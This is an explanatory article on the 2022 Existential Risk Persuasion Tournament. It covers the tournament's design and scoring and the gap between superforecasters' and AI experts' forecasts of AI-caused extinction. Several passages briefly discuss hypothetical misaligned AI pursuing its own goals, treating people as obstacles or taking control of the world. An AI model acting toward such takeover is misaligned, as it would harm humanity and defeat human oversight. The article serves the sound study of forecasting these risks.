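# AI extinction forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

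## What was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and how did it work?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organisation built around the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Participants estimated how likely these dangers were to occur by 2030, 2050 and 2100, debated the estimates in teams and wrote down their reasons.

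Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked.) The gap hardly narrowed over four months of paid debate. FRI published a 754-page report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, in July 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter account published in a peer-reviewed journal.

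### Why FRI ran it

Forecasting tournaments depend on feedback. Participants assign probabilities to events and are scored once the outcomes are known. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, describes the contest that made the method well known. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had five teams and a control group answer hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and moved the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, the original superforecasters, into elite teams.

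Human extinction meets none of these conditions. The dates are decades away, most people's probabilities are far below 10%, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Three months before the XPT opened, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the problem and most of the methods the tournament would use to address it.

Even once the outcome is known, scores are almost no help in identifying who best judged the risk of extinction. The usual penalty in forecasting contests is the Brier score, which Karger and his co-authors write as 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If humanity reaches 2031, their penalties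 are 0.0002 and 0.00000002. Both look perfect, although the first forecaster thought extinction a hundred times more likely. For such cases, Karger and his co-authors recommend a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of p, but it clearly separates these two forecasts (−4.6 against −9.2) only if extinction occurs.

FRI also wanted to compare specialists' estimates of the risk from AI with superforecasters', which nobody had done. Published estimates came mostly from surveys of researchers and from individual scholars, none of whom had a scored record on such matters. Superforecasters had a scored record, but on elections and border clashes, and no one had published paid forecasts from them on the risk of extinction by AI. Tetlock's earlier work gave some reason to distrust specialists here, since his 2005 book had reported that more prominent experts tended to make less accurate political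 forecasts. The 2022 paper ends with a bet that superforecasters would also win tournaments on existential risk. It predicts that specialists would be prone to false alarms that suited their own theories, but would probably be better at spotting early warning signs. It gives even odds on whether mixed teams would beat teams drawn from only one group.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has since said more simply that the tournament was meant to give people who argue about policy on these risks a reference set of probabilities, which they need if only to say how far they depart from it and why. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) adds the longer-term aim of checking whether people who forecast well on early questions also do well on later ones. Researchers will eventually be able to check this because the same people answered questions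 for 2024, 2030 and 2050.

### Who took part

FRI looked for experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and corporate laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (the tournament's working title), invited anyone who had studied the subject "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Hundreds of people answered. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.

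The 80 experts consisted of 32 AI experts, 15 general specialists in long-run risks to humanity, 12 experts on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. Because these numbers add up to 80, FRI's series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, must have swapped the head counts when it lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The total is 169 either way.

The 80 AI experts included well-published researchers from leading industrial and academic laboratories, but also graduate students and generalists from think tanks. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a leading cause, compared with 9%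 of the superforecasters. Most of the experts had thought hard about catastrophe before FRI contacted them, and a random sample of machine-learning researchers would probably look different.

The label "superforecaster" describes a person's past performance, which somebody had to check, and FRI relied on reputations from earlier contests. In an anonymous comment on a blog post about the results, one participant wrote that the organisers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he did not consider himself one. This single comment cannot show how common such cases were.

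For each question, FRI's report separates experts in the relevant field from experts in other fields. On AI risk, the first group had at most 32 AI experts, and fewer by the end because many experts dropped out. Figures for "all experts" include specialists on nuclear war or crops who may have known no more about AI than the superforecasters did.

### The four stages

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses the tournament's forecasts in an economic model. It also describes the stages of the tournament, in the same order that FRI planned and reported.

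1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Participants joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, discussed the questions and could then revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The enlarged team argued again and its members could revise again.
4. The merged teams read the forecasts and discussions of other teams, and members could update one last time.

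Participants first forecast alone because Karger and his co-authors wanted independent judgments before any discussion began. If people hear the group's opinion before forming their own, one confident person can sway everyone. Participants then worked in teams drawn from a single camp, which gave each camp time to organize its arguments before meeting the other. Because people submitted forecasts at every stage, FRI could see when their probabilities moved, if they did, and whether discussion with peers or with the other camp had changed them.

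Every team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, so the tournament had no control group of superforecasters who kept talking only among themselves for the same number of weeks. A shift in forecasts after the merger could have come from the other side's arguments, from more reading, or from news during the summer of 2022.

Participants communicated mostly in writing. Some who commented on FRI's announcement recalled discussing questions in threads that people read and answered at different times, with a dozen or so teammates whom they knew mainly by anonymous usernames. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions to concentrate on and encouraged them to go beyond these. Before starting, participants could take a training module on probabilistic reasoning which, according to the call for participants, had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial.

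Each team also had to write rationales, which summarised its members' arguments for higher and for lower forecasts on a question. One rationale will therefore often contain both the case that AI could kill everyone and the case that this is close to impossible. In much of the debate about AI, superforecasters far outnumbered AI specialists. FRI's digest of the AI discussions quotes nine teams, and if FRI spread the 32 AI experts evenly over nine merged teams, each had three or four of them at the outset. One team's rationale refers to "the team's AI expert" in the singular.

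Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between November 2022 and February 2023, participants could also fill in an unpaid postmortem survey. FRI used it to ask some questions that the tournament had left out, including how a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would change if human-level AI arrived by 2070.

### The questions about AI

Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172, presumably because most questions had several dates or parts, which a scorer has to mark separately. The topics ranged from renewable energy prices and AI benchmark results to human extinction. The dispute about AI risk centered on questions 3 and 4.

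For Question 3, on catastrophe, forecasters gave the probability that AI would cause the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the humans alive at the start of that period. With a world population of about eight billion in 2022, this means more than 800 million deaths. The same number of deaths spread over half a century would not count. FRI built its questions on pathogens in the same way but with a lower threshold. As Clancy reports them, a pathogen had to kill more than 1% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period within that period.

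In Question 4, forecasters gave the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". This definition is a little looser than the everyday meaning of extinction, since a few thousand survivors on remote islands would still count as extinction. But AI would still have to kill all but about one in every 1.6 million people, and many superforecasters based their case on how extremely demanding that condition is.

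For both questions, participants gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A forecaster's probability should never fall from one date to the next, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One participant recalled teammates who had rated an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050. Such errors are one reason to report medians, which a few absurd answers barely affect.

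The tournament's two thresholds, more than 10% of people dead and fewer than 5,000 alive, leave out some of the outcomes that worry AI researchers most. If AI systems took control of the world and kept eight billion people alive without any say in their future, many philosophers would call it an existential catastrophe, but it would meet neither threshold. An FRI employee later guessed that the designers had preferred extinction and mass death because they are easier to define precisely. That is sensible for a contest that needs clear outcomes, but it means the 0.38% and 3% forecasts are probabilities of near-total death and don't cover cases where people survive but lose control.

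Neither question specified how the harm would happen. Teams considered AI in the command of nuclear weapons, AI-designed pathogens, and systems that pursue their own goals and treat people as an obstacle. The last scenario involves alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Two of the main disagreements were over how hard alignment would be and whether governments and companies would keep badly aligned systems away from anything dangerous.

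The background material given to forecasters for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, which ranged from 0.05% to 10%. Four of them were 5%. The list followed a recommendation in the 2022 paper that forecasters compare their estimates with outside benchmarks, such as those in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Every participant who read the material therefore saw 5% several times before settling on a forecast.

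### What FRI paid for

The call for participants listed payments of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. At the advertised minimum of 36 to 48 hours, the lowest payment works out to roughly $40 to $55 an hour. Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which ran longer than the advertised 16 weeks.

FRI promised prizes for accuracy on questions with answers in 2024 and 2030, to be paid once those dates had passed. It could not wait until 2050 and 2100 to score the longer-range forecasts, so for those it paid participants for predicting the forecasts of other participants, a method known as reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good rationales.

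The reward for rationales is what made this a *persuasion* tournament. Ordinary contests give a forecaster no reason to share a good argument, since a rival who hears it may overtake them. Karger and his co-authors wanted to reward people for moving others, with a safeguard against mere eloquence. In their proposal, an argument's value is the average fall in its readers' squared error. If a reader held probability p before reading and p + Δ afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the reader's gain is

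(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

In a made-up example, an argument moves a reader's forecast from 40% to 60% on an event that then happens. The squared error drops from 0.36 to 0.16, and the argument's author earns 0.20. If the reader had gone down to 20%, the error would have risen to 0.64 and the author would have lost 0.28. The rule therefore penalizes persuasive people who mislead the other team.

The scoring formula needs an outcome, y, and the outcome for extinction by 2100 won't be known for most of a century. On the questions where the camps disagreed most, a tournament can therefore reward an argument for persuading people but can't check in time whether it persuaded them of something true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the incentives as covering both accurate forecasts and persuasive argument,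 and that combination works as intended for the near-term questions.

Outsiders wondered whether prize money distorts forecasts of extinction, since nobody can collect a prize after the end of the world and a forecaster who wanted the money would always bet on survival. In *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answers that most of the money wasn't for predicting extinction. Participants could earn it by persuading others, by forecasting smaller events that might precede a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or by guessing what other people would say.

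### How reciprocal scoring works

In the 2022 paper's version, the organiser divides able forecasters into two teams that cannot see each other's answers. Each person forecasts the event, and their prize shrinks with the square of the distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about the year 2100.

FRI used a variant in the XPT. Participants stated their own probability and, separately, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Here is how that plays out, with numbers invented for the purpose. Five superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%, and five AI experts put it at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The medians are 1% and 5%. (The averages would be 6.7% and 11.6%, which shows how far one extreme answer can pull an average while the median stays put.) Two other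 participants now try to predict those medians:

| Participant (invented) | Own forecast | Guess for superforecasters | Guess for AI experts | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8% | 2% | 6% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Erik | 1% | 1% | 15% | 0 + 100 = 100 |

Dana wins easily, even though her own forecast of 8% is above both medians and Erik's matches one of them exactly, because the score depends on their predictions of other people's beliefs. Under this rule, a participant's own forecast for 2100 did not directly affect their score. Squared distance in percentage points also barely penalizes large proportional errors in small probabilities. Somebody who guessed 0.01% for the superforecasters would be a hundred times too low but would lose about 1 point, the same as Dana lost by guessing 6% for the experts when the answer was 5%.

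Karger and his co-authors use a simple game to explain how guessing other people's opinions can bring forecasters nearer to the truth. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next hundred years, and they win a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing their answer alone. The organiser wants the last one but has no obvious way to bring it about. Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the work whatever happens, and that people who do the work tend to reach the same answer. Anyone who doesn't do the work will then fail to match Anna, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which everyone does it.

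The paper's appendix turns this into a model. Let θ be the best possible forecast, which nobody knows. A forecaster spends effort e, at a cost C(e), and receives a signal that scatters around θ with variance 1/e, so more effort means a sharper signal. The forecaster then submits a forecast f and ends up with

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing with the others. The best forecast is a weighted mean of the forecaster's guess about θ, with weight α/(α + π), and their guess about f̄, with weight π/(α + π). If all the other forecasters receive honest signals about the same θ, the forecaster's own signal is the best available guess at both quantities, so reporting it is the best choice whatever the size of the prize.

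The prize also encourages effort. When everyone reports their signal, the average of a very large crowd equals θ, so each person's expected loss is (α + π)/e plus the disutility of effort. A forecaster will keep working until (α + π)/e² equals the disutility of one more unit of effort, so a larger π makes them work harder. Without the prize, their only motive to work is love of truth.

All of this depends on conditions that an organiser has to create, and the paper lists ways they can fail. Forecasters may suppress private information because they fear the other team has never seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 members of a team miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so forecasters can safely use what they know. Friends on different teams may collude, which anonymous usernames make harder. Some forecasters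 will be lazy, so organisers can require contributions to the debate and offer prizes for rationales.

Stereotyping is the hardest problem to prevent. A forecaster who expects the other side to be biased will do best by predicting the bias. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who decides that the China hawks are obsessed with biological war and predicts their answers accordingly. To prevent this, the paper proposes that both teams consist of superforecasters with reputations for accuracy, so that neither has a caricature of the other to rely on. In the XPT, one side consisted of superforecasters and the other of specialists in catastrophe, and each could guess in advance roughly where the other stood on AI. A superforecaster who predicted a high number for the AI experts would get the same score for that prediction whether they understood the experts' arguments or knew only their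 reputation.

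## How far apart were the superforecasters and the AI experts?

When the tournament closed, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives both groups' medians for all three dates and the number of people included in each median. The ratios and gaps in this table are calculated from her figures.

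| Forecast | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |
| Extinction: superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts (29 people) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
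| Gap in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters at every date. Between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' falls, but the difference in percentage points grows. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' is one in a million, which is 200 times lower but a difference of only 0.02 percentage points. For 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', and the difference is 2.6 points.

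The difference in percentage points is the better guide to how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The ratio is more useful for judging how much evidence it would take to close the gap. By Bayes' rule, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear in a world heading for extinction by AI as in one that is not to move from 0.38% to 3%.

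The AI experts also placed a larger share of the century's extinction risk before 2050 than the superforecasters did. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2050 was 37% of their median for 2100, compared with 8% for the superforecasters. For catastrophe, the shares were much closer, at 42% and 34%.

Neither group's forecasts were extreme for 2022. Hadshar lists them alongside other published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI, which range from 0.0005% to 10% and use varying definitions and dates. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was put at 1.9%, between the two groups' figures.

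Other experienced forecasters had given much higher estimates. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 forecasters from Samotsvety, a team known for its results in public contests, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this figure is not comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction or even their 2.13% for catastrophe, but the gap is large enough to suggest that skill at short-range forecasting does not by itself lead people to low estimates. The reply on the institute's page was a guess that the Samotsvety forecasters had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

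### The spread within each group

The medians conceal enormous disagreement among individuals. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, worked through the raw data and converted each person's forecast of extinction by AI before 2100 into a constant yearly risk. He pooled all 163 forecasts, from superforecasters and from experts in every field. Converted back into totals for the whole period to 2100, his results are roughly as follows:

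| Position among the pooled forecasts, leaving out zeros | Extinction by AI before 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0001% |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

Even with the most extreme 5% of forecasts removed at each end, the highest yearly risk is nearly half a million times the lowest, so the choice of average matters a great deal. Grilo calculated the median, the mean and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives very small forecasts more weight. The largest of these was 22 times the smallest, compared with a factor of eight between superforecasters and AI experts.

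Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. Grilo left these answers out of his averages because he thinks nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive, though he supposes the forecasters only meant "astronomically low". Under the logarithmic score described earlier, a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if the event happened.

FRI reported that the superforecasters' probabilities of extinction by 2030 had a median of 0.0001% and a standard deviation of 2.6. Grilo suspected a mistake, and FRI replied in the comments on its summary that the standard deviation was in percentage points and that the distribution was very far from a bell curve. One superforecaster had initially put the probability at 21.9%. That answer and 87 answers of zero would together have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. So the large standard deviation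 is compatible with nearly all the superforecasters agreeing and one or two giving much higher probabilities.

The AI experts were divided too. The five who best predicted other participants' forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. With only 29 people in the group, others must have been well above 3% to balance them. The two groups' forecasts overlapped enough that a randomly chosen expert could easily have been less worried than a randomly chosen superforecaster.

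### Comparison with nuclear war

Experts might give higher probabilities than superforecasters for any danger, because people who study disasters think about them more. The nuclear war forecasts help test this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among 13 nuclear experts. For extinction from nuclear war, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%.

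| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 4 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.48 |

FRI concludes that superforecasters and experts disagreed less about nuclear risk than about AI risk. This is clearly true of their forecasts of catastrophe. For extinction, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts was almost the same for both risks. The gap was larger for AI only in percentage points, because both groups thought extinction by AI several times as likely as extinction by nuclear war.

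Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004% by 2100, Karger says in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He had thought that experts might be more worried about everything. Their agreement with the superforecasters on asteroids, where the historical record gives both groups a starting rate, suggests to him that something more specific explains their disagreement over AI and nuclear war.

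In the same interview, Karger at one point gives the AI extinction forecasts as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported those figures as the medians for extinction from *any* cause, and the 6% comes from experts in all fields.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

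### Extinction given a catastrophe

Unless it worked very slowly, an AI that wiped out humanity would first cause a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of all people. The probability of extinction is therefore roughly the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that the catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing a group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe gives an estimate of the second probability.

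| Extinction forecast divided by catastrophe forecast | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by 2100 | 18% | 25% |
| AI, by 2050 | 4% | 22% |
| AI, by 2030 | 1% | 6% |
| Nuclear weapons, by 2100 | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The two groups nearly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be to lead to extinction. If AI killed 800 million people, the typical superforecaster would think there was about one chance in six that it would go on to kill almost everyone else, and the typical AI expert would say one in four. The AI experts' extinction forecast is eight times the superforecasters', mainly because they think a catastrophe is 5.6 times as likely. They think extinction after a catastrophe is only 1.4 times as likely. Many superforecasters stressed how hard it would be to reach the last few thousand people, but on these figures that argument explains little of the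 gap for 2100.

The pattern is reversed for nuclear war, where the two groups differed twofold on the chance of a catastrophe and almost fourfold on the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. FRI suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a war.

The two groups' agreement about AI does not extend to the earlier dates. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 4% chance of ending in extinction, and the experts gave it 22%. Perhaps the superforecasters thought AI might kill a great many people by mid-century, for example through an accident or a war, but would not yet be able to kill everyone, while the experts thought it might already be that capable. If so, the two groups partly disagreed about when AI will become powerful.

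### How much of the gap is about timing?

If the AI experts considered AI no more dangerous than the superforecasters did but expected powerful AI to arrive sooner, they would still give a higher probability of extinction by 2100, because more of the century would remain for something to go wrong.

FRI asked participants when an AI system would first meet four conditions: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster chose 2060 and the median AI expert 2046. Each forecaster also gave an early date, with a 5% chance that the system would arrive sooner, and a late date, with a 5% chance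 that it would arrive later. The median early and late dates were 2035 and 2120 for the superforecasters, and 2029 and 2100 for the AI experts. The 14-year difference between the groups is small compared with these ranges, and only nine AI experts answered.

On another question, the two groups' forecasts were proportionally closer for later years. Participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The median superforecaster gave 1% for 2030, 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, while the median AI expert gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Only five AI experts answered, so each of their medians is one person's answer.

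Karger makes a similar point with a question about when an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers. The experts said 2038 and the superforecasters 2050, which he regards as broad agreement that AI will advance quickly. The groups also differed little or not at all in how well they expected AI to score by 2030 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to a passage of FRI's report that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Scott Alexander concludes on that blog, from the Bostrom question, that most participants expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

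Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, disagrees. In an account that Alexander quotes, he guesses that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. He writes that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress as more of the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments.

The postmortem survey gives some support to each of them. FRI asked respondents for the probability of AGI by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13% and the median AI expert 20%. FRI then asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters said 1% and the AI experts 6%.

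Multiplying the two answers gives the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 *and* humanity is extinct by 2100:

| | Superforecasters (78 people) | AI experts (23 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Product | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9.2 |
| The respondents' own tournament forecasts of extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) | 8.9 |

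Almost all of the ninefold difference comes from the second row. If the superforecasters had adopted the AI experts' view of when AGI would arrive but kept their own view of what it would do, their product would have risen from 0.13% to 0.2%. If they had kept their own view of when AGI would arrive but adopted the experts' 6%, it would have risen to 0.78%. On these figures, Alexander is right that the argument was mainly about what happens after AGI.

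In both groups, the products come to about 60% of what the same people had forecast in the tournament. The remaining 0.095 percentage points for superforecasters and 0.8 for AI experts must come from other routes to extinction, such as AGI that arrives after 2070 or dangerous systems that fall short of AGI. The experts' probability for those routes was also about eight times the superforecasters'.

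### Doubts about the decomposition

Using a different definition of powerful AI changes the result. FRI also asked about "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the world economy, in some year, more than 15% larger than in any year before. The superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the AI experts 15%, a fourfold difference. Assuming it did happen, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the AI experts at 3%, a threefold difference. With this definition, disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains slightly more of the gap than disagreement about what happens afterward.

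The AGI version deserves more weight because its products account for most of each group's total forecast, while the products for transformative AI account for only about a fifth. But the sixfold and 1.5-fold figures depend on what respondents took "AGI" to mean. The definition is broad enough that one person could imagine very good office software and another a machine that can outwit governments. The 1% and 6% may therefore partly reflect McCluskey's disagreement about how powerful AI will be.

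The gap may also reflect some disagreement about timing. When FRI asked the same question for 2200 instead of 2100, the superforecasters' answer rose from 1% to 3% and the AI experts' from 6% to 7%, so the ratio between them fell from six to a little over two. The typical AI expert apparently believed that if AGI killed everyone, it would do so within a few decades, while the superforecasters thought the danger would take longer to develop.

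The wording of the conditional question is also a problem because, as Hadshar quotes it, the question was about the probability of "human extinction" and didn't specify AI as the cause. She treats the answers as forecasts of extinction *by AI*. On that reading, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070. But 1% was also their median forecast in the tournament for extinction from all causes by 2100. If respondents took the question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have raised their estimate.

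The arithmetic is also only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of AGI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of extinction after AGI at 30%, 1% and 2% respectively. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 3%, 0.5% and 1.8%, with a median of 1.8%, but multiplying the two medians, 50% and 2%, gives 1%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe is approximate for the same reason.

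The unpaid survey was also weaker than the tournament because respondents did not discuss their answers with one another. Respondents were on the whole less worried than the full groups. The median forecast for extinction by AI was 0.225% among superforecasters who responded, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters, and 2% among AI experts who responded, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Some respondents may also have answered before seeing ChatGPT and others after.

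Some of the answers contradict each other. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed with the nearly identical claim that AGI would arise within 50 years. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

The answers on economic growth are worse. The median AI expert put the chance of a year with more than 15% growth at 15% by 2070 but only 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 3.75% and 3%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. The transformative-AI version of the decomposition relies on the 2070 answers.

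Forecasts of when AI would arrive also depended heavily on how FRI asked. Superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 with Bostrom as the judge, and the superforecasters in the survey gave it 13% by 2070 when they had to judge it against a definition. Hadshar's team also put some of the superforecasters' tournament forecasts, such as those on the price of computing, into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. The model then gave about a 35% chance by 2070, roughly nine times the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when FRI asked them directly. The comparison is loose, because affordable computing power does not guarantee that anyone will build the system, and the model still relies on Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power it would take.

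For these reasons, the numbers support only a rough conclusion. The AI experts expected powerful AI somewhat earlier than the superforecasters did, but the AGI answers suggest that an earlier date alone would not have raised the superforecasters' extinction estimates much.

### Where participants would spend money

Both groups nevertheless thought the world should do more about AI. FRI asked three questions about allocating resources, both when participants joined and in the postmortem survey. In the first two, participants divided an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. In the third, they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

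Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that in the postmortem survey the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to preventing nuclear war and put AI second.

The exception fits the superforecasters' forecasts, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Hadshar explains the other answers by pointing out that the $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to existing efforts. A superforecaster can believe that nuclear war deserves more money in total and still give the next dollar to AI because so few people are working on it. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI amounts to an expected loss of some 30 million lives.

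## What arguments did the teams give for and against extinction by AI?

The best source on why the two camps disagreed is the rationales, in which each team summarised its members' arguments. Hadshar sorted what the teams wrote about AI by topic and quoted it at length, identifying the nine teams by number, from 336 to 344.

### How much the rationales can tell

The teams used phrases such as "some team members" and "many forecasters" without saying how many people held each view. Team 336, for instance, recorded the idea that humanity may live in a simulation whose operators would stop anyone from building AGI. In Hadshar's list, this idea has the same weight as the argument that current methods will run into limits, and a reader cannot tell how many people believed either.

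The teams also rarely recorded who made an argument. Team 341 was an exception, crediting one to its AI expert. Team 337 wrote of "optimists" and "pessimists", but those labels don't necessarily correspond to superforecasters and experts. Since superforecasters far outnumbered AI specialists in most of these discussions, some of the arguments for high forecasts probably came from superforecasters.

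A few active teams and people may have had an outsized influence on the record. Hadshar quotes team 341 about twenty times in her account of AI risk and team 340 only four times. One participant recalled in a comment on the results that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Teams also filed some arguments on the wrong side. Team 343, for example, supported a lower forecast with a scenario in which AI makes the planet too cold for people.

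The rationales record the teams' arguments well but are weak evidence of which ones changed anyone's mind, especially since people often choose a number first and find reasons for it afterward. The forecasts offer a partial check, because an argument that mattered should have had some effect on them.

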